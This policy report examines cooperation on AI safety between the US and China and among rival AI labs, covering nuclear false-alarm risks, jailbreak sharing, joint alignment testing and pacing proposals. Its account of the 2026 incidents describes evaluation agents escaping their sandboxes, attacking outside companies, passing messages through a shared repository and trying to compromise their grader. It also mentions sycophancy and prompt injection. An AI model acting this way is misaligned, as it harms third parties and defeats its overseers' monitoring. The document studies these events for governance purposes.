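| Testing | Logs of cases in which a system departed from what its operators expected | Sun |
| Crisis communication | Notice of exercises with drone swarms, and set procedures for reporting unintended effects | Kahl |
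| Crisis communication | A channel used only to establish what has gone wrong | Qi |

Kahl favours measures that need little inspection because military AI is very hard to inspect. Hacking software can sit on civilian as well as military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. Opening a system far enough to prove how it works could expose its weaknesses to the other side. Exchanging testing principles avoids this problem, but the principles might be too general for either side to learn much from them, since both armed forces presumably already agree that they should test a weapon before using it.

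The limit on targets is more demanding. Each government needs the other's nuclear command to receive accurate information in a crisis and to be able to stop an unauthorised launch. But intelligence agencies want to get into nuclear command networks, and a government that finds an intruder there may not be able to tell spying from preparation for sabotage.

### A false alarm, step by step

Suppose American and Chinese forces are facing each other near Taiwan. An American warning system uses AI to combine data from satellites and radars. Sunlight on high cloud produces a pattern new to the system, which falsely reports missiles rising from eastern China.

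The officers on duty have to decide how much to trust the report. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given hour before the alarm, the chance after the alarm is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)). In a calm year, *p* might be one in 100,000, and the alarm would raise it to about 1 per cent. If the officers put *p* at one in 100 during the crisis, the same alarm raises it to about 91 per cent. A false alarm is therefore far more convincing during the crisis, even though the system's reliability hasn't changed.

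A second warning system would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If both systems use the same model, or models trained on the same data, they may fail together, and officers will mistake the shared error for independent confirmation.

The Americans disperse their bombers as a precaution while the president considers what to do. Chinese sensors detect the movement. China's leaders know they have launched nothing, but they don't know that an American system has misread sunlight on a cloud, so they may conclude that the United States is preparing to strike first. Qi warns that a weaker nuclear power in this position might fear losing its weapons unless it uses them. China moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases, and the Americans detect this too. Each side now has accurate evidence that the other is preparing for war. People have made every decision, so neither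 side has broken the 2024 promise.

A phone call might stop this, but a denial would achieve little, because Beijing would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. The two sides would use Qi's channel to check whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. They would fill in a short template with the time of the event, what it affected, how sure they were of who was responsible, any signs of deception and what they had done to contain it. In this case, the Americans could say where and when they thought the missiles had risen. China could then keep its mobile launchers where American satellites could see them. This would be more convincing than a denial because it would leave the launchers exposed if the Americans were planning to attack.

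The call has drawbacks for the Americans too, since it reveals what their sensors can see and that they can make mistakes. They also have to know that the voice on the line is genuine. Kahl proposes agreed ways to verify voice and text messages, and a promise by each side not to use AI to fake the other's official communications. The officials would need to have practised, because they would have so few minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The joint crisis simulations Sun proposes would be one way to produce some.

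### Sharing weapon locks with the Soviet Union

The United States has helped a nuclear rival avoid accidents before. It gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons that open only with the right code. In June 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons spread among NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The American military had resisted the locks, partly because it feared that one would malfunction in a war. The Department of Defense still requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise. These two requirements can conflict, because a lock makes an unauthorised detonation less likely but a faulty one could prevent an authorised launch.

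*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. The Americans shared designs for locks that prevent unauthorised launches, because such a launch by the Soviets could have killed Americans, and a lock does not make a missile more accurate or destructive. The Soviets did not have to trust the Americans, since Soviet engineers could build the locks and choose the codes. The United States kept its own codes and the inner workings of its warheads secret, because detailed drawings could have helped the Soviets improve their weapons or get past the lock on a captured American one.

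Kahl similarly proposes exchanging principles for testing software, but not code. Some ideas could pass between rivals as easily as the basic lock designs did. For example, one country could advise the other to confirm every missile warning with a sensor that does not depend on the same AI model. The other could do this with its own equipment, and would have good reason to even if it distrusted the source.

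The comparison is weaker in other respects. A lock works at a single point, between the order and the explosion, and stops people who lack the code. In the false alarm over Taiwan, the danger is that a president who has the code will believe a mistaken warning, which no single device can prevent.

Software for military warning is also harder to share without helping a rival fight. A method that makes a model better at telling missiles from clouds may also make it better at finding hidden launchers, which China relies on to survive a first strike. Software changes with every update, so last year's test results may be poor evidence of how the current version performs. The two countries would have to keep exchanging advice, whereas the Soviets could use the basic lock designs without further American help.

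### Do promises matter if nobody can check them?

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration he signed there. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the declaration's words on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric". His objection applies even more strongly to promises about AI, because inspectors can't measure how much a commander relies on a machine's advice the way they can count warheads.

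Supporters reply that a promise sets expectations. An official who opposes an automated launch system can cite the president's words against it, and a later leader may find it awkward to take them back. Some evidence supports this. Chinese scholars still treat the 2024 statement as a foundation for further agreements, and two years later a Treasury secretary from the other American party claimed credit for a similar one. Domestic rules probably matter more, though. Qi notes that the US Department of Defense already requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

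They also argue that making promises opens channels for further talks. So far the evidence for this is weak. Official talks on nuclear arms had already stalled when Biden and Xi made their statement, and two years later the declaration in Shenzhen set no date for the nuclear dialogue it promised.

Some promises are easier than others to check without inspectors. Suppose China agreed to announce its exercises with drone swarms. If American satellites then saw a large unannounced one, the United States would know that China had broken the agreement. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither could inspect the other's warning centres, but each would know whether it had been notified. China and the United States could make the same promise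 about AI warning systems without first agreeing on what "human control" means.

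## Cooperation among rival AI companies

A government may learn late that an AI system has failed, because the company that built it will often notice first. Six companies have an arrangement for telling each other. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three subjects:

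- Flaws in models. These include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.
- Threats to models. Members can describe who is trying to break into a model or manipulate it, and how.
- Capabilities of concern. Members can tell each other what models can do towards making weapons of mass destruction, hacking or acting on their own.

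Forum members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company could test its own model with jailbreaks shared by a rival, or use them to train the model to refuse. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would detect other uses.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange whole collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They use a confidential channel with rules that protect intellectual property and keep them within competition law. Rival states have no similar channel. The exchange of jailbreaks goes further than many of the published lists. The 2026 Singapore text doesn't flag attack methods for sharing, and Knight and Singer would keep elicitation methods out of talks with China.

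It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works, because the Frontier Model Forum gives no count of the warnings shared and no example of a flaw that one company fixed after another's warning. The Forum credits the arrangement with better safeguards at member companies. It has also used the shared information to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, such as a biology question that either a student or a poisoner might ask. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but a yearly count of warnings would reveal little.

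### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Companies do much of their alignment testing internally and publish it late or never, which Anthropic thinks can leave blind spots. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other temporary access to their models with relaxed safety filters, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The testers used an API, the interface through which customers' software sends questions to a model, so they did not need to see the model's weights. Each company also kept its own tests, although its competitor could presumably have read the questions as they passed through its servers.

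Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether each other's models helped people do harm, acted to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing to outsiders or could undermine tests and human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. They also tested for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. VentureBeat reports that o4-mini was among the models that resisted jailbreaks. Both accounts could be right, because a model may resist a jailbreak and still agree to a harmful request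 made directly.

The exercise avoided some of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues see in joint evaluations, since neither company handed over a model and each chose which tests to run. But it came too late to affect a release, because the models were already public and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Testing before release would help users more, but it would reveal upcoming models to a competitor.

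### Proposals to slow down together

The best-known proposals of 2026 were mostly about the speed of AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

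The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, a request quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They do not ask any company to slow down now. They argue that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Such tools would presumably include ways to verify agreements, but the request does not name a research project for the companies to share.

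Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. They check whether it follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
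2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China, Amodei describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

The first step supports the second, because a company has more reason to respect a limit if someone inside its competitors can confirm that they do too. Amodei would use the time gained for alignment and interpretability research, among other things, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of his steps involves companies doing this research together.

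Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators the same access at his company. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't support any specific policy.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could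 therefore pass their audits after quite different tests.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All but xAI and Nvidia belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign.

| Arrangement or proposal | Knowledge to share | Conduct to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, 2025 | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Use of the information for safety only |
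| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Results of alignment tests | None |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools for pacing, not specified | A slowdown, if one becomes necessary |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Evaluators' reports on incidents and practices | Evaluators' access, safety standards, limits on speed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Best practices | Monitoring, audits, board oversight |

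### What came of the pledges

The companies have made the most progress on outside evaluation, which each can arrange alone. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

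Depending on the task, these assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers of its reports can learn what it could not check.

Researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and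 a worried employee may not want OpenAI involved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presents the programme as a way to keep its commitments under the accord and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires only an outside auditor, so OpenAI can satisfy it while giving evaluators much less access than Altman promised.

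Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data before Amodei made his proposal. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

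An evaluator can confirm a fact about a company without revealing the methods behind it, as verifying an agreement requires. But this does little to spread safety knowledge. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic and might find the same fault in both, but its confidentiality terms would determine whether it could tell either company that the other had it too.

### The hacking incidents as a test of disclosure

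Agents from an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. OpenAI told the public the next day and named a second victim, Modal Labs, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day would not have helped in the week before OpenAI understood what had happened.

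METR published a detailed investigation on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their test environments and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that they communicated through a software repository that their separate test environments shared.

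The shared repository may be the most useful detail for a competitor. Any company that runs many agents at once could check whether its agents have a similar way to pass messages, without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models. It would want to know about the repository in July, before running its next test. OpenAI may have told the other members through the Forum, but outsiders can't know because the channel is confidential.

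The Forum's categories also fit this kind of incident imperfectly. Its definition of "threats" covers people who attack a company's models, but here the models were the attackers. A member could report the agents' behaviour as a capability of concern, since that category includes hacking and autonomy. But the Forum's list of flaws is about models, so it doesn't clearly cover the company's faulty test environment.

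Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If Anthropic had noticed the break-ins in April and warned its competitors, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July.

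There may be many more incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has tested that claim yet, and some of the 80 may be minor, but minor incidents are still worth sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that near-misses and early warning signs are better shared voluntarily than through compulsory reports, because they can be useful for safety even when they are too minor to report to a regulator.

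### What holds companies back

Companies, unlike states, have to worry about competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to pace AI development could look like a plan to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers only partial protection. It requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and it can spare members who register the venture from paying triple damages.

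Two companies that exchange jailbreaks and repair their models still compete on price, quality and release dates. If they instead agree that neither will release a new model before June, customers have to wait for both, much as they would under a cartel. A court might find that agreement illegal even if the companies had a good safety reason for it.

The law therefore leaves competitors more room to share safety research than to slow down together, yet most 2026 proposals are about slowing down. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and wants an exemption from antitrust law. The White House accord can't provide one because it is voluntary and doesn't change the statute.

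The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel anyway, because only large companies could afford to meet the rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If regulators came to expect spending on that scale, a start-up could not compete. The objection applies much less to sharing jailbreaks, which could save a newcomer money, but companies outside the Forum don't receive them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

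Fear of lawsuits may also keep companies quiet. The Forum warns that members will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or legal claims, or triggers a duty to report to a regulator. However, in a follow-up essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation. These positions are compatible if the law protects the act of warning a competitor but still lets victims sue over the harm itself. Without such protection, a company's account of its mistake could be used as evidence against it.

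Joint testing also creates a risk of distillation, because a tester who sends a model thousands of questions and keeps the answers could use them to train a copy. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Briefly reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after their joint exercise, in a dispute over terms of use. Companies that want to test each other's models regularly would have to agree in advance on what the tester may do with the answers.

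### Whether any of this reaches China

No Chinese company belongs to the Forum or signed the White House accord. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. His essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, according to the New Indian Express. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep it out of global governance.

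Chinese developers have made separate promises, including the domestic safety commitments of 2024 and July 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Google. These documents mainly concern how each company manages its own risks. They don't set up a channel for Chinese and American developers to share jailbreaks with each other.

Admitting a Chinese company to the Forum would be difficult. Holland & Knight lists export controls among the legal risks of agreements between AI companies, and American members would need to know which technical details they could lawfully send to China. They also could not be sure who else would read what they shared, because of China's rules on reporting incidents to the authorities. The new incident channel between the American and Chinese governments might carry some warnings instead.

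Published work avoids most of these obstacles. Chinese developers could read the 2025 test results from OpenAI and Anthropic on the day they appeared, and they can read the public parts of METR's reports. Company staff from both countries contributed to the Singapore texts. Only the Forum's members have its jailbreak collections, which would help a Chinese developer repair a model that criminals everywhere can download.

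## Areas on which the lists agree, and the reasons given

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn each other about flaws, attackers and dangerous capabilities. Scientists, Chinese officials and American policy writers name much the same subjects, though often for different reasons.

In the table, "named" means a document proposes that competitors share information in an area, agree on a standard or do research together. "Limits" means the proposal covers only part of the area or specifies what to hold back. A dash means the document makes no such proposal, even if it discusses the subject or calls for research on it. Both Singapore editions get a dash for alignment because they discuss it at length but never flag it as an area of mutual interest. The table counts proposals in their introductions as well as their flags, but not the 2026 edition's general remark that research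 on managing AI's risks is "often" of mutual interest.

Some columns combine several documents. The American writers are Chan, Kahl, Knight and Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander. The Chinese scholars are Xiao, Sun and Cai, and the Chinese plans are the 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan. In these columns, a cell is filled if any document makes a proposal, and marked "limits" if any document states a limit. Political conditions such as reciprocity do not count as limits.

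| Area | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 | Bucknall and colleagues | IDAIS statements | American writers | Chinese scholars | Chinese plans | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Named | Named | Named | Named | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Evaluation methods | Limits | Named | Limits | Limits | Limits | Named | Named | Limits |
| Incident reporting | Named | Named | Named | Named | Limits | Named | Named | Limits |
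| Agreement verification | Limits | Limits | Limits | Named | – | – | – | – |
| Risk-management practice | Named | Named | Named | Named | Limits | Named | Named | – |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Named | Named | Limits |
| Open-weight safeguards | – | Named | – | Named | Named | – | Named | – |
| Alignment research | – | – | – | Named | Limits | Named | – | – |
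| Nuclear command | – | – | – | – | Limits | Named | – | – |

Some of these marks were close calls. The Chinese plans mention misuse by terrorists without singling out biology or hacking. The Chinese scholars get a mark for thresholds because Sun proposes classifying risks together, although this stops short of setting a threshold. Bucknall and colleagues get a mark for misuse because they suggest comparing how well monitoring tools catch cyberattacks and biological hazards, although they are wary of joint tests of the models themselves. They also say what to hold back in verification but still rate it among the safer areas, so "Limits" is not a measure of danger.

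Evaluation methods, incident reporting and misuse appear in all eight columns, and risk-management practice in seven. Most of this agreement is about fairly shallow cooperation. For incidents and misuse, the usual proposal is to exchange information. For thresholds and risk management, the proposal is more often a common standard that each side would apply at home.

Most evaluation proposals call only for comparing methods, although the Chinese plans would have countries recognise each other's results. Even friendly governments have found it hard to do more. In February 2026 a network of government AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and the EU, agreed on principles for evaluations, such as reproducibility and transparency. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the institutes had not yet decided what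 information to share.

Joint research, the deepest kind of cooperation, is most prominent in work on verifying compliance with agreements. The Venice scientists wanted international teams to develop verification methods and try to defeat them.

### Four reasons for cooperating

#### An accident anywhere hurts everyone

Bengio and colleagues have in mind attacks that cross borders and accidents that turn people everywhere against a technology, as they say happened with nuclear energy and space shuttles.

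The argument about borders is strong for engineered viruses, attacks on shared software and models that anyone can download. It is weaker for accidents that mainly affect one company's customers. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic enough to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. This hurt those users and OpenAI's reputation, but other companies may have gained customers. The argument about public unease could apply to such a case only if people respond to a scandal by giving up chatbots, and they might switch to a different one instead.

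This reason supports cooperation on preventing misuse and on safeguards for open-weight models. It also supports cooperation on nuclear command, since a war that began with a false alarm would kill people on both sides. It is the best argument for sharing alignment research too, but it doesn't remove the worry that the shared research could also advance capabilities.

#### The work gives little competitive edge

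Bengio and colleagues claim in their note for policymakers that such cooperation is harmless. This answers an objection but isn't a reason to cooperate, because plenty of harmless work isn't worth doing together. The claim applies to a shared definition of an incident, a threshold in plain words, or a filter for child abuse material.

The claim that safety gives no competitive edge is weaker when customers care more about safety, and the same text gives a reason to doubt it for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues call worries about reliability and security a leading bottleneck to the adoption of agents. One worry is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions, for instance on a web page, hijack an agent that reads them. A company that solved this problem first could sell agents to customers who now refuse them, so it would have a good commercial reason to keep the solution secret.

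The argument is weakest for alignment, because of spillover, but Bucknall and colleagues mention one technique that a state might share. It would reliably make AI systems less likely to copy and improve themselves without human approval. A state might share it provided that doing so reduces the overall risk to the world and reveals no commercial or military secrets. The first condition is hard to check in advance, because a developer that trusted the technique might feel free to build more dangerous systems.

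#### The work is useless unless both sides take part

Agreement verification is the clearest case for cooperation. A country that checks only its own data centres learns nothing about its rival's, and the rival has no reason to believe the results. A joint method is useful only if the two governments make an agreement to check.

Safeguards on open-weight models are nearly useless if only one developer adopts them. An attacker who finds that weapons knowledge has been filtered out of one model can download another. The filter still does some good while the unfiltered models are less capable.

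Incident reporting is useful within a single company, but it is more useful when companies share their reports, especially for rare faults. Suppose six companies run similar agents, and a certain dangerous fault appears at each of them about once every three years. If they share their records, each company will wait an average of six months to learn of the fault, rather than three years.

Most other areas don't depend on joint work. A country can test its own models and improve its own risk management whatever its rival does, which is why Sheehan thinks the two countries can mostly work in parallel. Likewise, a government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons is less likely to launch them by mistake, even if the other government doesn't promise to do the same.

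Evaluation methods appear in every column, but none of these three reasons fits them well. Each country gains if its rival tests carefully, but it can do its own testing alone, and the methods for eliciting dangerous abilities give a competitive advantage. This probably explains why five of the eight columns include evaluation only with limits.

#### Cooperation builds trust for harder matters

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. They say it helped arms control agreements progress. The scientists were developing something that a testing agreement would need, so the case is good evidence for easy work that produces tools for hard work, but weaker evidence for friendly projects in general.

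A common definition of an AI incident would pass this stricter test because officials would need one for a hotline or a treaty. Comparing risk-management practices would also pass, because each side would learn how the other decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

Goodwill alone has often failed to keep cooperation going through political disputes. China, for example, suspended several sets of talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The hope of building trust is a reasonable basis for choosing between two equally useful projects, but it doesn't justify a project that has no other use. It does somewhat strengthen the case for promising to keep nuclear weapons under human control, since Chinese scholars already treat that promise as a foundation for further agreements.

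### Do competing aircraft makers pool accident data?

Both Singapore editions argue for incident reporting by comparing it to aviation. Tegmark and colleagues say competing manufacturers share accident data "voluntarily", and Bengio and colleagues say they "pool" it. These descriptions make the arrangement sound more voluntary than it is.

Governments run most of the system. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes normally investigates. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. The manufacturer's engineers usually help, but government investigators control the evidence and normally publish what they find. Boeing learns about an Airbus crash mainly from their report. If a faulty part caused the crash, regulators can order every airline that uses the part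 to replace it. The law also requires airliners to carry flight recorders, so investigators usually have evidence to examine.

Legal protections make people more willing to talk. The annex makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame. American law bars the use of the accident board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

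AI lacks nearly all of this. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but as a private organisation it had no legal power to demand evidence. Developers also have no common equivalent of a flight recorder. Bengio and colleagues report that tools for monitoring agents are mostly confined to individual systems, although standards for recording what agents do are beginning to appear. A company that describes its own failure may have that description used against it in a lawsuit, and no international regulator can order every developer to fix the same fault.

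AI failures can also be harder to notice than a crash. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. A programme like NASA's, which does not wait for an obvious accident, might have caught the problem earlier, and AI companies could set one up without a treaty.

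The comparison also fits companies better than hostile governments, since Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries. The United States and China work together under the same aviation rules, but with mixed results. After a China Eastern Boeing crashed in 2022, American investigators helped read its recorders, but three years later China had still not published a final report.

Both introductions also cite Boeing and Airbus to support cooperation on verification and risk evaluations, where the comparison is weaker. A test of an AI system's hacking ability can show a rival how to build a system that is better at hacking. Aviation has no obvious equivalent to this risk, since an accident report explains what went wrong with an aircraft that many airlines already fly.

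### The same people on several lists

According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a page on FAR.AI's website, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed those from Beijing and Venice. All five sit on the committee behind the 2026 Singapore text, and all except Yao sat on the 2025 committee. Six of the eight members of the 2025 committee had already signed at least one IDAIS statement, as had at least eight of the fourteen members of the 2026 committee.

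Both Singapore editions cite a paper by Bucknall and colleagues for their idea of mutual interest. Siddiqui, Trager, McGurk and Bengio co-wrote that paper and also signed the Venice statement. Bucknall and colleagues give the Venice meeting as an example of support for cooperation on verification, then assess verification and find it well suited to cooperation. Their paper is dated 17 April 2025, nine days before the first Singapore meeting. Siddiqui and Trager contributed to that meeting's report, which cites the paper when it names verification as a possible area for cooperation. The Venice statement, the paper and the two Singapore editions all endorse verification, but much of that agreement is one group of people passing on an idea.

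Counting the four columns with this overlap as one leaves five. Incident reporting, evaluation methods and misuse appear in all five, so the agreement on them does not depend on the overlapping columns. Verification of agreements appears in four of the original eight columns but only one of these five.

The remaining columns are not fully independent either. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the 2026 Singapore committee and contributed to the 2025 text. Chan, Kahl and Sun take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which Xiao's centre co-hosts. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people work on both AI safety and relations between the United States and China.

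The shared ideas may still be right. Yao and Zhang have publicly supported cooperation with Western scientists since 2023, which is good evidence that their support is sincere, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists who were not at the meetings think. Agreement between groups with different aims is more informative. The Chinese government and a group of American AI companies both want to exchange information about threats, and they are unlikely to have got the idea from each other.

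The narrow support for verification may have more to do with what people expect governments to do than with its merits. Chan doesn't think Washington and Beijing will currently accept binding limits on their own conduct, so his proposals contain little that either would need to verify. The Venice scientists wanted red lines that every country would have to respect, which would be hard to enforce without verification.

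## Where the lists disagree about what is safe to share

Every column of the comparison includes evaluation methods, but the lists differ on how much of an evaluation to share. In *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025), of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that the United States and China should do joint research and red-team testing, and that they can do so without shared laws. The China Daily version of this argument adds that both countries already pay for such experiments at home, so working together would save effort and cover more dangers. RAND had suggested in January 2025 that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting instead.

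### Which parts of a biology test could rivals share?

Sheehan counts methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens, among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. RAND worries that a test can help train the ability it measures. Both can be right, because some parts of a test would help a weapon-maker much more than others.

Suppose an American institute wants to know whether a new model helps beginners with laboratory biology. It recruits 120 people who have never worked in a laboratory, and gives half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless task, growing baker's yeast without contaminating it. Researchers call this an uplift study, because it measures how much the model adds. With the model, 18 of 60 people succeed, compared with 9 of 60 without it, a gain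 of 15 percentage points. Before the study, the institute had set its threshold at a gain of 20 points.

With groups this size, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true gain could be anything from roughly zero to 30 points, and the institute can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. A Chinese institute that heard only that the model had doubled beginners' success would think the result much firmer than it is. To judge the result, it would need to know the size of the groups and what the second group used, neither of which would help anyone make a weapon.

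The American institute also asks the model written questions about more sensitive biology. Its elicitation methods for these questions include testing a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

None of the lists discusses this exact test. The table applies what their authors say about evaluations in general, so some entries are inferences.

| Part of the test | Who would release it | Who would hold it back |
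|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in words | Song and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, Bucknall and colleagues, RAND | Nobody |
| Design of the experiment | Bengio and colleagues, Sheehan, Knight and Singer | RAND |
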